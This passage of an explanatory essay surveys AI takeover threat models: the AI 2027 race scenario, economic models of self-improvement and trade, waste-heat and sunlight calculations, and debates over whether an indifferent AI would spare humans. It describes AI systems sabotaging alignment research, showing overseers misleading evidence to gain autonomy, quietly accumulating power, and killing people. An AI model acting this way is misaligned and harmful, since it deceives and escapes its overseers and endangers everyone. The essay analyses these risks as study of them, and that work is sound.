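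People might also offer the system an alternative to fighting. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a "model amnesty" on Astral Codex Ten, in which a company or government rewards any misaligned AI that turns itself in. A paperclip maximiser might get a million paperclips. Researchers could then ask it what it wants, learn where its training went wrong and recall other copies of the same model. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Alexander that he worried most about whether people would keep their promise, since AIs have no legal rights and a frightened public might object.

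A strict paperclip maximiser would be hard to buy off in this way. If a takeover would bring it a trillion paperclips, it would value a guaranteed million no more than a one-in-a-million chance of taking over. The amnesty would work better on an AI that had modest wants or saw almost no chance of winning.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and another colleague, tells a detailed story of a system that waits. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses each of its AI systems to help build the next, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. OpenBrain's system Agent-4 has learned from training to like succeeding at tasks and making AI more capable, and it treats honesty rules as an annoying constraint. It barely cares what people want. It doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because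 OpenBrain is about to let it design its own successor.

An older system, Agent-3, finds evidence against Agent-4. Adding noise to Agent-4's workings improves its results on some alignment tasks, as if it had been sabotaging them. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about this, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario's summary, also titled AI 2027, adds that the people making this decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

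By November, OpenBrain is using Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 shows the committee the evidence its members want to see and receives more autonomy in return. In December it is advising members of Congress and military leaders. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could still probably "pull the plug", so it builds political influence gradually and mostly follows the rules. According to the scenario, December is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

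In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, and the authorities almost always give it. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones centrally planned by AI. Human workers build the first factories by following the AI's detailed instructions, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. Left to itself, this robot economy would double in about a year. As robots take over more of the work, Agent-5 has less need for human labour, which is its main reason for keeping people alive.

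In the scenario, the killing happens in mid-2030, according to a sentence that the Des Moines newspaper Cityview quoted from it in February 2026. The AI uses biological weapons, and most people die within hours. By then, people have had no real chance of taking back control for about two and a half years.

The story combines a fast takeoff with a slower takeover. In the scenario's forecast, AI goes from matching the best human programmers to outperforming people at every cognitive task between March and December 2027. The AI gains control through a committee vote and a series of permissions, without a visible uprising. The deaths are sudden and deliberate, but come only after a long delay.

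Kokotajlo and his colleagues stress how uncertain their scenario is. They compare predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later variant, the AI Futures Project says that 2027 was its single most likely year for superhuman AI when the scenario came out, not its median forecast. The group expects much the same events if the date is 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on how fast takeoff is than on when it begins. The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but it may still be unlikely, because it needs a long series of decisions to go the AI's way.

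Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts the last step of the scenario. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that widespread real-time sequencing of viruses would detect a quietly spreading weapon. The scenario treats nanobots and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun as emerging technology by 2030, and he thinks a world that advanced could also put defences in place much faster than today's governments do.

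Buterin also wants individuals to have their own AIs that are loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied, in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, or learns it too late. Lifland thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could tell if an AI was aligned. Their replies also apply to the virus detectors. Buterin's objection is strong if people run the detectors, but if they have handed that work to Agent-5 too, the detectors may never raise an alarm.

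### Would a paperclip maximiser build something stronger than itself?

Agent-4 can safely create Agent-5 because it has found a way to make Agent-5 serve it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans doubts that a paperclip maximiser could count on this. He argues that it would face the same problem controlling a stronger successor that people face controlling it, and would therefore refuse to build one.

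His model is a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one at no cost and the weak can't form alliances. People are ranked by strength from 0 to 1, and a person with strength s holds resources f(s). The AI starts with strength 0. Reaching strength y costs it c(y), and it can then take whatever belongs to anyone weaker. Its net gain is

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next person's resources are worth more than the resources it must use to become able to take them. If that is true for everyone up to the strongest person, it ends up with everything. Each step has to use resources the AI has already taken, so it starts with the weakest people and works upwards. Gans doesn't say how long this takes, but the model could easily describe a slow takeover.

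For example, suppose everyone has an equal share of resources that total 1. If reaching strength y uses up y²/4 of these resources, the AI takes everything and has 0.75 left. If it uses up y², the AI stops at strength 0.5, has 0.25 left and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it needs an AI whose goal is to gain power. Such an AI would be stronger than the paperclip maximiser and would try to take everything, including the maximiser's resources. The maximiser can foresee that it would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the other AI on. It would still use research AIs, because they couldn't take anything from it, and they would refuse to build a power-seeker for the same reason the maximiser does. The maximiser would have to get its materials by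 voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence couldn't make people worse off.

Gans doubts that giving the successor the goal of handing everything it takes to its maker would solve this. The successor would have to switch itself off once it had finished, but it would stay on and keep gathering power as long as it saw some chance that its maker might need it again. It would also use resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. Bostrom's agent with the 32 paperclips has the same trouble stopping.

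An AI might instead become more powerful while staying bound to its original goal. It would then face no threat from a successor and would take people's resources just as it does in the simpler model. Gans says he can't settle whether this is possible, and he presents his result as conditions that might give some assurance.

Gans's argument is also weaker than it looks if the maximiser has even a small chance of controlling its successor. Suppose it has 10 units of resources and could end up with a million through a successor that obeyed it. Even if a disobedient successor would leave it with nothing, the maximiser would gain on average by building a successor as long as the chance of obedience was above one in 100,000. A maximiser with little to lose would take risks that no sensible human owner would accept. It would hold back, as Gans argues, only if it was almost certain to lose control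 or already had most of what it could gain.

In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, running at sixty times human speed, solve this problem within weeks. The scenario calls the problem technically difficult but assumes that Agent-4 can solve it. If the problem took years instead, a misaligned AI would have a reason to slow its own improvement, and people would have more time to discover its goals.

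### Making an AI pay for the harm it causes

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a restraint that comes from outside the AI. They treat a paperclip maximiser's damage like pollution, which is excessive when the polluter doesn't pay for it. They propose an economic rule called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Everyone states how much they value each possible outcome, and the mechanism chooses the outcome a* with the highest total value. If vⱼ(a) is the value that agent j puts on outcome a, then agent i pays

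maxₐ Σ vⱼ(a) − Σ vⱼ(a*)

where both sums leave out i. The payment equals the harm that i's participation does to everyone else. With this rule, no agent can gain by misstating its own values, whatever the others state.

If a paperclip maker would gain 3 from stripping a field that residents value at 5, the mechanism prevents the stripping. As paperclip production grows and threatens the other agents, they put a higher value on stopping it. Ng and his co-authors also expect each extra paperclip to earn the maker less, so at some point the mechanism stops production.

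But if better machines raise the maker's gain to 8, the mechanism lets the maker strip the field for a payment of 5. The payment goes to the mechanism, so the residents may get nothing. The assumption that the reward falls is also doubtful. It makes sense for an AI that gets its reward from outside and can't fake it, but a true paperclip maximiser values the trillionth paperclip as much as the first.

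Ng and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The first is that the agents must be on a roughly equal footing. Social controls of this kind fail if one superintelligent agent's welfare dominates everyone else's, which could happen by design, by accident or because the rich get richer. The second is that nobody can force powerful AIs to use the mechanism outside platforms built for it. These limits are serious for a slow takeover because a weak AI would have good reason to follow the rules and could grow rich by doing so. By the time it had a reason to break them, it might be too strong for anyone to enforce them.

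An AI might also undermine a market without breaking its rules. The same paper includes a simulation in which two oil refineries bid for 15,000 pollution permits. With simple bidding strategies, they paid 11.2 million dollars in total, or about 750 dollars a permit. Ng and his co-authors then replaced these strategies with learning programs. When each program was rewarded for its own profit, the average price settled at 100 dollars. When they were rewarded for joint profit, they learned to drive the price down to zero, although all they could observe about each other was how many permits each had won. The researchers chose the shared reward, so the collusion wasn't spontaneous. But the result means that a price on harm may be far too low when the bidders have learned to hold it down.

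### Whether intelligence brings power

The AI researcher Toby Walsh objected more generally in 2026 that intelligence is not power. Knowing how to run a power station doesn't give anyone control of it, and many very clever people have little influence. If this is right, a superintelligence could have an excellent plan for taking over the world but no means of carrying it out.

Gans's model separates an AI's understanding from its strength, so his AI may understand everything about self-improvement but still has strength 0 when people switch it on. The early takeover stories, in which a system becomes superintelligent in days and is then unbeatable, need an explanation of how it gets factories and weapons. Walsh's objection is a good objection to any story that leaves this out.

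Walsh's objection is weaker against a scenario in which people hand over power themselves. Alexander described this route on Astral Codex Ten before Walsh raised it. In his account, people give AIs control of the economy because they are useful, and perhaps of the military too, because other countries are doing the same. At first, people can still do enough damage to make fighting them a bad idea, but that ability declines as the AIs gain wealth, numbers and technology. There may never be a moment when the AIs "go rogue".

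*AI 2027* relies on the same kind of delegation. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and persuasion as a typical corporate lobbyist, because it tells officials what many of them already believe and gives them an advantage over China.

Walsh's objection then depends on how much people would hand over and whether they would stop in time. They could refuse to let AIs own property, a proposal Gans mentions, or keep AIs away from weapons. They could also vote the other way on a committee like OpenBrain's. Alexander is not very confident that they would. He compares this to the European conquest of the Americas, when a native leader losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and the other side then had to make a deal with the French. Everyone could see what was happening, but they couldn't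 coordinate well enough to stop it. He expects the decision about AI to be even harder, because people won't be sure that the systems are misaligned.

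## How using up the Earth's resources would kill people

In *AI 2027*, the AI kills people deliberately, with biological weapons. In the paperclip story, people could die without any weapons being used, because the machines keep taking resources until people can't live on what is left. The machines could take the land that people grow food on, overheat the planet with their power stations and factories, or build structures in space that block the sunlight. They could also use people's bodies as raw material, which is the most famous of these routes but the least plausible.

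### People's bodies as material

People still often explain the danger with Bostrom's 1999 remark that an AI might be slightly better off with our atoms. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is "less likely than was previously thought" to kill people directly for their atoms, because it could benefit in several ways from keeping them alive.

A machine collecting carbon or energy would get nearly all of it from sources other than human bodies. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimates that living matter contains about 10⁷ joules of recoverable chemical energy per kilogram. At that rate, eight billion people weighing 60 kilograms each would yield about 5 × 10¹⁸ joules, as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 40 seconds. Their bodies also contain only about one ten-thousandth of the carbon in living things.

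Freitas was writing about "grey goo", an imagined swarm of microscopic machines that turn the living world into copies of themselves. He calls this ecophagy, or eating the environment. Living things would suit the machines better than rock because they would supply both carbon and fuel. Rock in the Earth's crust contains roughly a thousandth as much carbon by weight and hardly any usable energy. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, whereas designs for such machines typically need at least 100,000 watts.

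If this happened, people would die along with the forests, although their atoms would add almost nothing to the total. Nobody can build such machines yet. Freitas thought they were very unlikely to arise by accident, because designing a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would take a long, deliberate effort. His argument is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might make that effort.

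### Loss of land and food

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures for sunlight suggested that land is worth more to a machine than the organisms on it. A machine could also get more energy from land than a farmer could. By Freitas's figures, plants on an average square metre of land store about 16 million joules a year. A solar panel that converted a fifth of the sunlight there into electricity would produce about 730 million joules, or 45 times as much, in a form that machines can use but people can't eat.

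Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might cover the Earth's entire surface with solar cells, or use that surface to launch its first space projects with rockets and electromagnetic guns, destroying human habitats and spoiling the atmosphere. They also point out that losing its place in the environment to competitors is usually a bigger threat to a species than predators or disease.

The loss could be hard to notice at first. Suppose solar panels on land supplied all the world's power, and power use doubled every year from today's level of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts). The robot economy in *AI 2027* grows at about that rate. The panels would cover less than a tenth of the land after four years, half of it after about six and a half years, and all of it a year later.

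People could survive on much less land than they farm now. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, estimates that all human bodies together give off about 1 terawatt of heat, so people need roughly that much energy from food. If indoor farms could turn 1 per cent of their electricity into food, feeding everyone would take about 100 terawatts. This is five times present power use, but only about 3 per cent of what solar panels on all the land would produce. So people would starve only if whoever controlled the panels withheld that share.

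### Waste heat

Nearly all the power that machines use ends up as heat, whatever work they do with it. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) studies how long a technological civilisation can keep increasing its energy use before it makes its planet uninhabitable. The paper is not about AI takeover, but the same physics would apply to machines run by an AI.

They put world energy use in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 20.5 terawatts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre. Multiplying this by the area of the Earth's disc, and taking off the 30 per cent that the Earth reflects, gives about 121,000 terawatts of absorbed sunlight. (Freitas has a higher figure, 175,000 terawatts, because he doesn't subtract the reflected part.)

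The Earth absorbs about 5,900 times as much power from sunlight as people use. If power use doubled every year, it would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight after about 6 years (log₂ 59) and 100 per cent after about 12.5 years (log₂ 5,900).

A planet gets rid of extra heat by becoming warmer, since the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If S is the absorbed sunlight and P is the heat from machines, the average surface temperature rises by roughly

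ΔT = 288 × [(1 + P/S)^(1/4) − 1]

where 288 kelvin, or 15°C, is the present average. The table applies this formula to yearly doubling and includes the three rises that Balbi and Lingam use as danger thresholds: 6, 12 and 42 degrees.

| Power use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Years of doubling | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,210 | 1% | 5.9 | 0.7°C |
| 10,400 | 9% | 9.0 | 6°C |
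| 21,500 | 18% | 10.0 | 12°C |
| 87,600 | 72% | 12.1 | 42°C |
| 121,000 | 100% | 12.5 | 54°C |

The Earth would eventually settle at these temperatures, but the oceans would delay the warming by absorbing heat. Freitas puts the heat capacity of the oceans and the upper crust at about 10²⁵ joules per degree. If the heat spread evenly through both, twelve and a half years of growth would warm them by only about half a degree. But surface water mixes very slowly with the deep ocean, so the land and the sea surface would warm much sooner. The formula also leaves out the extra water vapour, a greenhouse gas, that warmer air holds.

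An AI system could kill people by overheating the Earth, even if nobody intended it. Each new power station adds a little heat, and a system built to maximise paperclips could use the power to make more of them. Machines could also keep working at temperatures that would kill people and crops. Heat makes machines less reliable, so the system would have some reason to limit it. In an example from Freitas, a tiny force sensor makes an error in 0.2 per cent of measurements at 27°C and in 3 per cent at 227°C. But a system that limited its heat only to protect its equipment might stop far too late to keep people alive.

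The calculation depends most on the rate of growth. Freitas put power use in 1998 at 12 terawatts, so it has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since then. At that rate, power use would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight in about 200 years and equal all of it in about 440 years.

The warming also depends on where the power comes from. Burning all the world's coal would supply 121,000 terawatts for only a month or two, so the machines would need nuclear fusion or something similar. Solar panels on the ground mostly produce heat from sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, although they may be darker than the surface they cover and so absorb more. Even a completely black Earth would end up only about 27 degrees warmer than it is now. That would still be disastrous, but adding more panels on the ground could not warm it any further.

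A system could also reflect some sunlight away to offset the heat it produces, but this would leave less light for crops. It could avoid the heating problem by moving its industry off the planet, unless it beamed the power back to Earth.

Freitas used the same physics to work out how fast grey goo could spread. If each machine copied itself in 100 seconds and nothing slowed it down, the descendants of a single machine could consume all life on Earth in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to carry the machines around the world from one place, but starting from a million places would cut this to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower.

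Heat sets a stricter limit. If the machines released 100 million joules for every kilogram they processed, processing the world's 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter would release 5 × 10²³ joules. In Freitas's model, an Earth 4 degrees warmer radiates about 10,000 extra terawatts, so it would need around 20 months to radiate that heat. Letting the planet reach the boiling point of water would shorten this to about 12 days.

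He found this encouraging, because people monitoring the Earth could detect the warming and respond. Peter McCluskey objected that the machines could kill living things without fully converting them. They might turn a tenth of the local living matter into more machines and store the rest, which could let the destruction spread about ten times faster. That would cut the 20-month estimate to two months. An early warning would also be useless if people had already lost the power to act on it.

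### Loss of sunlight to structures in space

The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system designed to gather as much energy as possible would have a strong reason to build collectors in space. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI whose goals do not concern the Earth. It moves into space and builds a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which shades the Earth as a side effect. Exhaust from its starships might also expose the Earth to dangerous radiation.

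Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how quickly a civilisation could build such a swarm by taking Mercury apart. They wanted to know how easily humans or aliens could colonise other galaxies, and weren't discussing an AI takeover. They assume that machines do all the work and that:

- a third of the sunlight reaching the collectors becomes useful power, after losses from sending it back to Mercury
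- the project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet
- a tenth of the power goes into launching material, and the rest into processing it or into losses
- turning material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years
- half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, dismantling the planet takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

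A rough calculation shows why the growth is so fast. The first square kilometre of panels supplies about 3 billion watts, enough to launch 33 kilograms of rock a second. In a year, that provides the material for about 135 square kilometres of new collectors. By the time the first of these start working, five years after launch, several hundred more square kilometres are on the way. Six such rounds take about 30 years and produce roughly enough collectors to surround the Sun.

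Armstrong and Sandberg say the details hardly matter as long as the collectors supply the power to make more collectors. If each batch took 20 years to start work instead of five, the project would still take only about a century. Heat might be a bigger problem. The assumptions allow about 50 million joules per kilogram for processing and losses, more than enough to vaporise rock, so much of the processing would probably have to happen away from the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a factory in orbit and acknowledge that cooling Mercury's core could be difficult.

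A swarm at Mercury's distance would lie between the Sun and the Earth. For about the first 25 years, people would notice almost no change in the sunlight, and then most of it could disappear within a few years. The Earth might not freeze, because the collectors would eventually give off most of the energy they absorbed as infrared radiation, and some of this would reach the Earth. But plants can't live on infrared, so farming would still fail. People could grow food under lamps if they had about 100 terawatts of power available and enough warning to build the farms.

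The danger would be greater still if the system used the Earth as building material. Turchin and Denkenberger think large-scale engineering in the solar system might require dismantling the Earth. Water, life, volcanoes and the movement of the crust have concentrated many rare elements into deposits on Earth, and asteroids are a good source of only some of them. With the efficiencies Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a finished swarm could supply enough energy to take the Earth apart in well under a year.

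Freitas uses the term "grey dust" for a way to block sunlight without going into space. Solar-powered airborne machines would build copies of themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air until they covered the sky. He thought machines made almost entirely of those four elements would be very difficult to build but possible in theory.

### Deaths without a weapon

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares put the same conclusion in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superintelligence might be able to build the industry assumed in the heat and sunlight calculations, but that doesn't mean it would get the chance.

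The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, was more sceptical in its report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to do harm). They concluded that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still cause great devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

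The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considers human extinction possible but very hard to bring about. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause it and that pandemics are a bigger threat. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports that RAND's researchers did not think AI could cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. The researchers warned that this could change if governments gave AI a part in nuclear decisions, or if AI gained access without permission. In their pathogen scenario, people still oversee and carry out the attack.

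According to the subheading of Vermeer's own article in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, "a little math" shows that extinction wouldn't be easy. It is certainly hard to kill everyone with a weapon. A weapon that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 survivors, perhaps scattered across remote places, and an AI that wanted to kill them too would have to find them.

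None of RAND's three scenarios is about an AI using up land, energy or sunlight. Malicious geoengineering comes closest, since it also changes conditions for everyone on the planet, but somebody has to intend the harm. Waste heat and a darkened Sun would also affect the most isolated survivors, without anyone having to find them. But they would require an enormous industry that kept growing for years or decades without people stopping it. RAND's doubts therefore apply most directly to an AI that tries to kill everyone to take control, and much less to one that already has control and keeps building.

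## Whether a system in control would leave people alive

A system with enough industry to overheat the Earth or block out the Sun could also build more carefully and leave people alive. It might kill everyone anyway, confine some people in a small space, or move its work off the planet and ignore us. Sparing people would take very little of its resources, so the dispute is mostly about whether an AI with little or no interest in people would give up even that much.

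### What sparing people would cost

By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, catches only what falls on a disc of area πR². In metres, its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A system that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and keep nearly everything else. The gap would have to be wider than the Earth, because the Sun is about a hundred times as wide and light reaches us from its whole disc. But collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed us.

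People could live on much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight the Earth receives. Growing their food under lamps would take 100 terawatts, which is still less than a thousandth of that sunlight.

The system would probably lose more by slowing down. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At the rate Ord gives for galaxies drifting out of reach, a month's delay would lose the system about one part in 60 billion of the resources it could eventually use. Greenblatt doubts that even preserving the Earth's environment would take as much as a billionth of those resources.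 Keeping people only as uploads, meaning digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth.

The system would give up more by sparing the Sun if it wanted the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. A system that wanted to turn that mass into computers would have to leave it alone to keep the Earth in daylight. It could use the mass and still keep people alive by moving them to farms lit by lamps.

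### The sunlight argument

Some people conclude from these figures that superintelligences would leave us alone. Yudkowsky attributes the argument to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. Like Tipler, they say resources are so plentiful elsewhere that an AI would have no use for the Earth's.

He replied in 2024, in an essay that MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The essay compares the Earth's share of the Sun's output to 77 dollars of the roughly 170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Arnault won't send you 77 dollars just because he can easily afford it; he would have to want to. Similarly, an AI that lets sunlight through to the Earth has slightly less energy for everything else, and it gets nothing in return if it doesn't care about anything on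 Earth.

Yudkowsky's argument seems right for an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It doesn't show that an AI would be that indifferent, and he doesn't claim that it does. He was answering people who argue from the size of the solar system alone that an AI would leave us alive. He adds that if engineers could make an AI care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since 0.8 terawatts would be enough to keep us alive.

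Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. Suppose OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and never bothered anyone. He says the company would call this a failure and build another. Even if most AIs had modest wants, companies would keep trying to make more ambitious ones because ambitious AIs are more profitable. This is a good reason not to rely on AIs being modest before a takeover. It is less convincing afterwards, because a modest system that was already in control could stop companies from building its successor.

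### Whether people could pay their way

An indifferent AI might still spare people if it got something in return. A common objection is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks we don't because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or mending things in places we can't reach. She guesses that a colony of a million ants, which eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about 5 dollars' worth of food. If we could communicate with ants, we might offer them a plate of honey to leave the house instead of killing them.

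AIs can talk to us, so a communication barrier wouldn't prevent trade. But Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems will probably learn to do everything we can. She expects we might still have niche uses for a while after AI becomes very powerful.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, partly a reply to Grace, Soares argues that our usefulness would not protect us for long, because a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He compares us to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are mostly alive because some people like having them around.

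In economics, comparative advantage is a well-known reason to expect trade even when one side is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes all 60 buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

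The calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will stay alive, and it leaves out the land and energy they need to do so, which Freedonia might prefer to take. Suppose a person's work earns an AI 10 paperclips a day, and the field that feeds that person could power machines that make 1,000. The AI gains from trading with the person, but it gains a hundred times as much from taking the field. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks comparative advantage could leave most people with well-paid jobs, but he allows that starving people to make more AI could be profitable if energy can be turned into more computing power.

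Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when trade would be enough. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce without people. If it doesn't care about them, it will give them at most a share 1 − θ of the resources in return for their help. Let x be the share they need to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can keep them that well off only if

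x < 1 − θ

and the share must also be large enough to keep them working. For example, an AI that could produce 95 per cent of its output alone would give up at most 5 per cent of the resources. If people need 2 per cent, both sides can gain. Once the AI can produce 99 per cent alone, they can't. Making the AI richer doesn't change this, because a richer AI gains more from people's help but also gives up more by leaving them resources.

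Even if the AI still needs human help, the people who supply it may not get much. If several identical groups can each provide that help, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni concludes that the AI's dependence on humans protects only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere.

His test is whether people stay as well off as before. They could survive on much less, so an AI could fail the test and still leave them alive. But an AI that needed nothing from people would lose output on every unit of resources it left them, including the small amount they need to survive.

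### Threats and promises

People might also get resources by being able to fight for them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein uses a model from political science in which two sides either fight over resources or agree to divide them. If side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the resources, A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful agreement leaves an extra d to share. If the odds are even and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both do better under any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

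The agreement can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each demands at least 0.56, and the two demands add up to more than there is to divide. Goldstein expects this to be a serious problem between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has never been such a war to learn from. An agreement can also fail because one side is getting stronger. People have little reason to accept a deal today if the AI will be able to demand a better one next year. Some deals would also change the balance of power, since an AI would become weaker by accepting an off switch and stronger by winning the right to improve itself.

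Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He says that models like his don't apply when one side is far more powerful, as when people step on ant-hills. So they are more useful for predicting whether a takeover would be violent than for predicting what would happen afterwards.

In theory, though, even a very weak threat could give people a lot of bargaining power. If they still had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, they could hold out for about a millionth of all the resources, a thousand times the billionth that Greenblatt gives as an upper limit on what sparing us would take. But the AI could remove the threat instead of giving up those resources. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Soares's post, thinks that a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble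 from humanity far below one in a billion. After that, it would have no selfish reason to keep any promise it had made. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind an AI to future terms while people can still halt its development.

A system in control might also kill people because they could cause it trouble. Soares points out that a civilisation that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a real danger to the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them well enough to prevent this.

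Another commenter replied that monitoring people would take little energy, since several superintelligent guards for every person would not use much compared with people's own bodies. Even if each person's guards used ten times as much energy as that person's body, the total would be 8 terawatts, or less than one part in 20,000 of the sunlight the Earth receives. An AI that cared even slightly about people could easily spare this much. A completely indifferent one would still choose whichever option used fewer resources, and killing people might use fewer than guarding them for ever.

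Laws might protect people who could make no threats of their own. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law that everyone accepts matters most, and that people could then live on income from what they own. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein have proposed giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides benefit from continued trade. Their proposal excludes the most capable AIs, which may not need anything from people. Mohseni objects that once people have lost their power, somebody else has to enforce the law. If an AI enforces it, people depend on how much that AI cares about them, and a law built into the AI would be a form of alignment.

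### How much an AI would have to care

If people have nothing to sell and no way to threaten the system, their survival depends on it caring about them at least a little. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes much more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Christiano disagrees. He guesses that an AI could gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing us, so even a slight preference either way would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of the world's income is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend far more than that on minor goals, such as protecting the environment or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks there are many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He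 puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, compared with the 99 per cent he associates with Soares's view.

Soares replied that he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but that it might satisfy that preference by building an improved version of us. Similarly, people who decided to preserve nature might still want to end the suffering of wild animals, and would end up with something very different from nature. In his view, an AI that replaced us with happier copies would have killed us.

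Slight concern for people might also not be enough to keep them alive, depending on whether it grows with the AI's wealth. One reader of Greenblatt's notes described an AI that counts killing a person as a loss of 1 and a star for its own use as a gain of 1,000. It would lose more by killing eight billion people than it would gain from the solar system. The reader thought such an AI was very unlikely, but expected that it would slow its expansion to spare people.

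This AI would probably lose more by delaying than by killing everyone alive. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach. With 100 billion stars in each, they would be worth about 4 × 10²³ to this AI. It would lose about 7 × 10¹² by delaying for a month, more than 800 times the value it puts on everyone alive. An AI would spare us more reliably if it set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor goals, as governments do when they spend part of their budget on conservation.

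Mohseni gets a similar result for an AI that no longer needs people. It gives weight α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. For people to stay as well off as before AI, the weight must satisfy

α ≥ κx / (κx + b)

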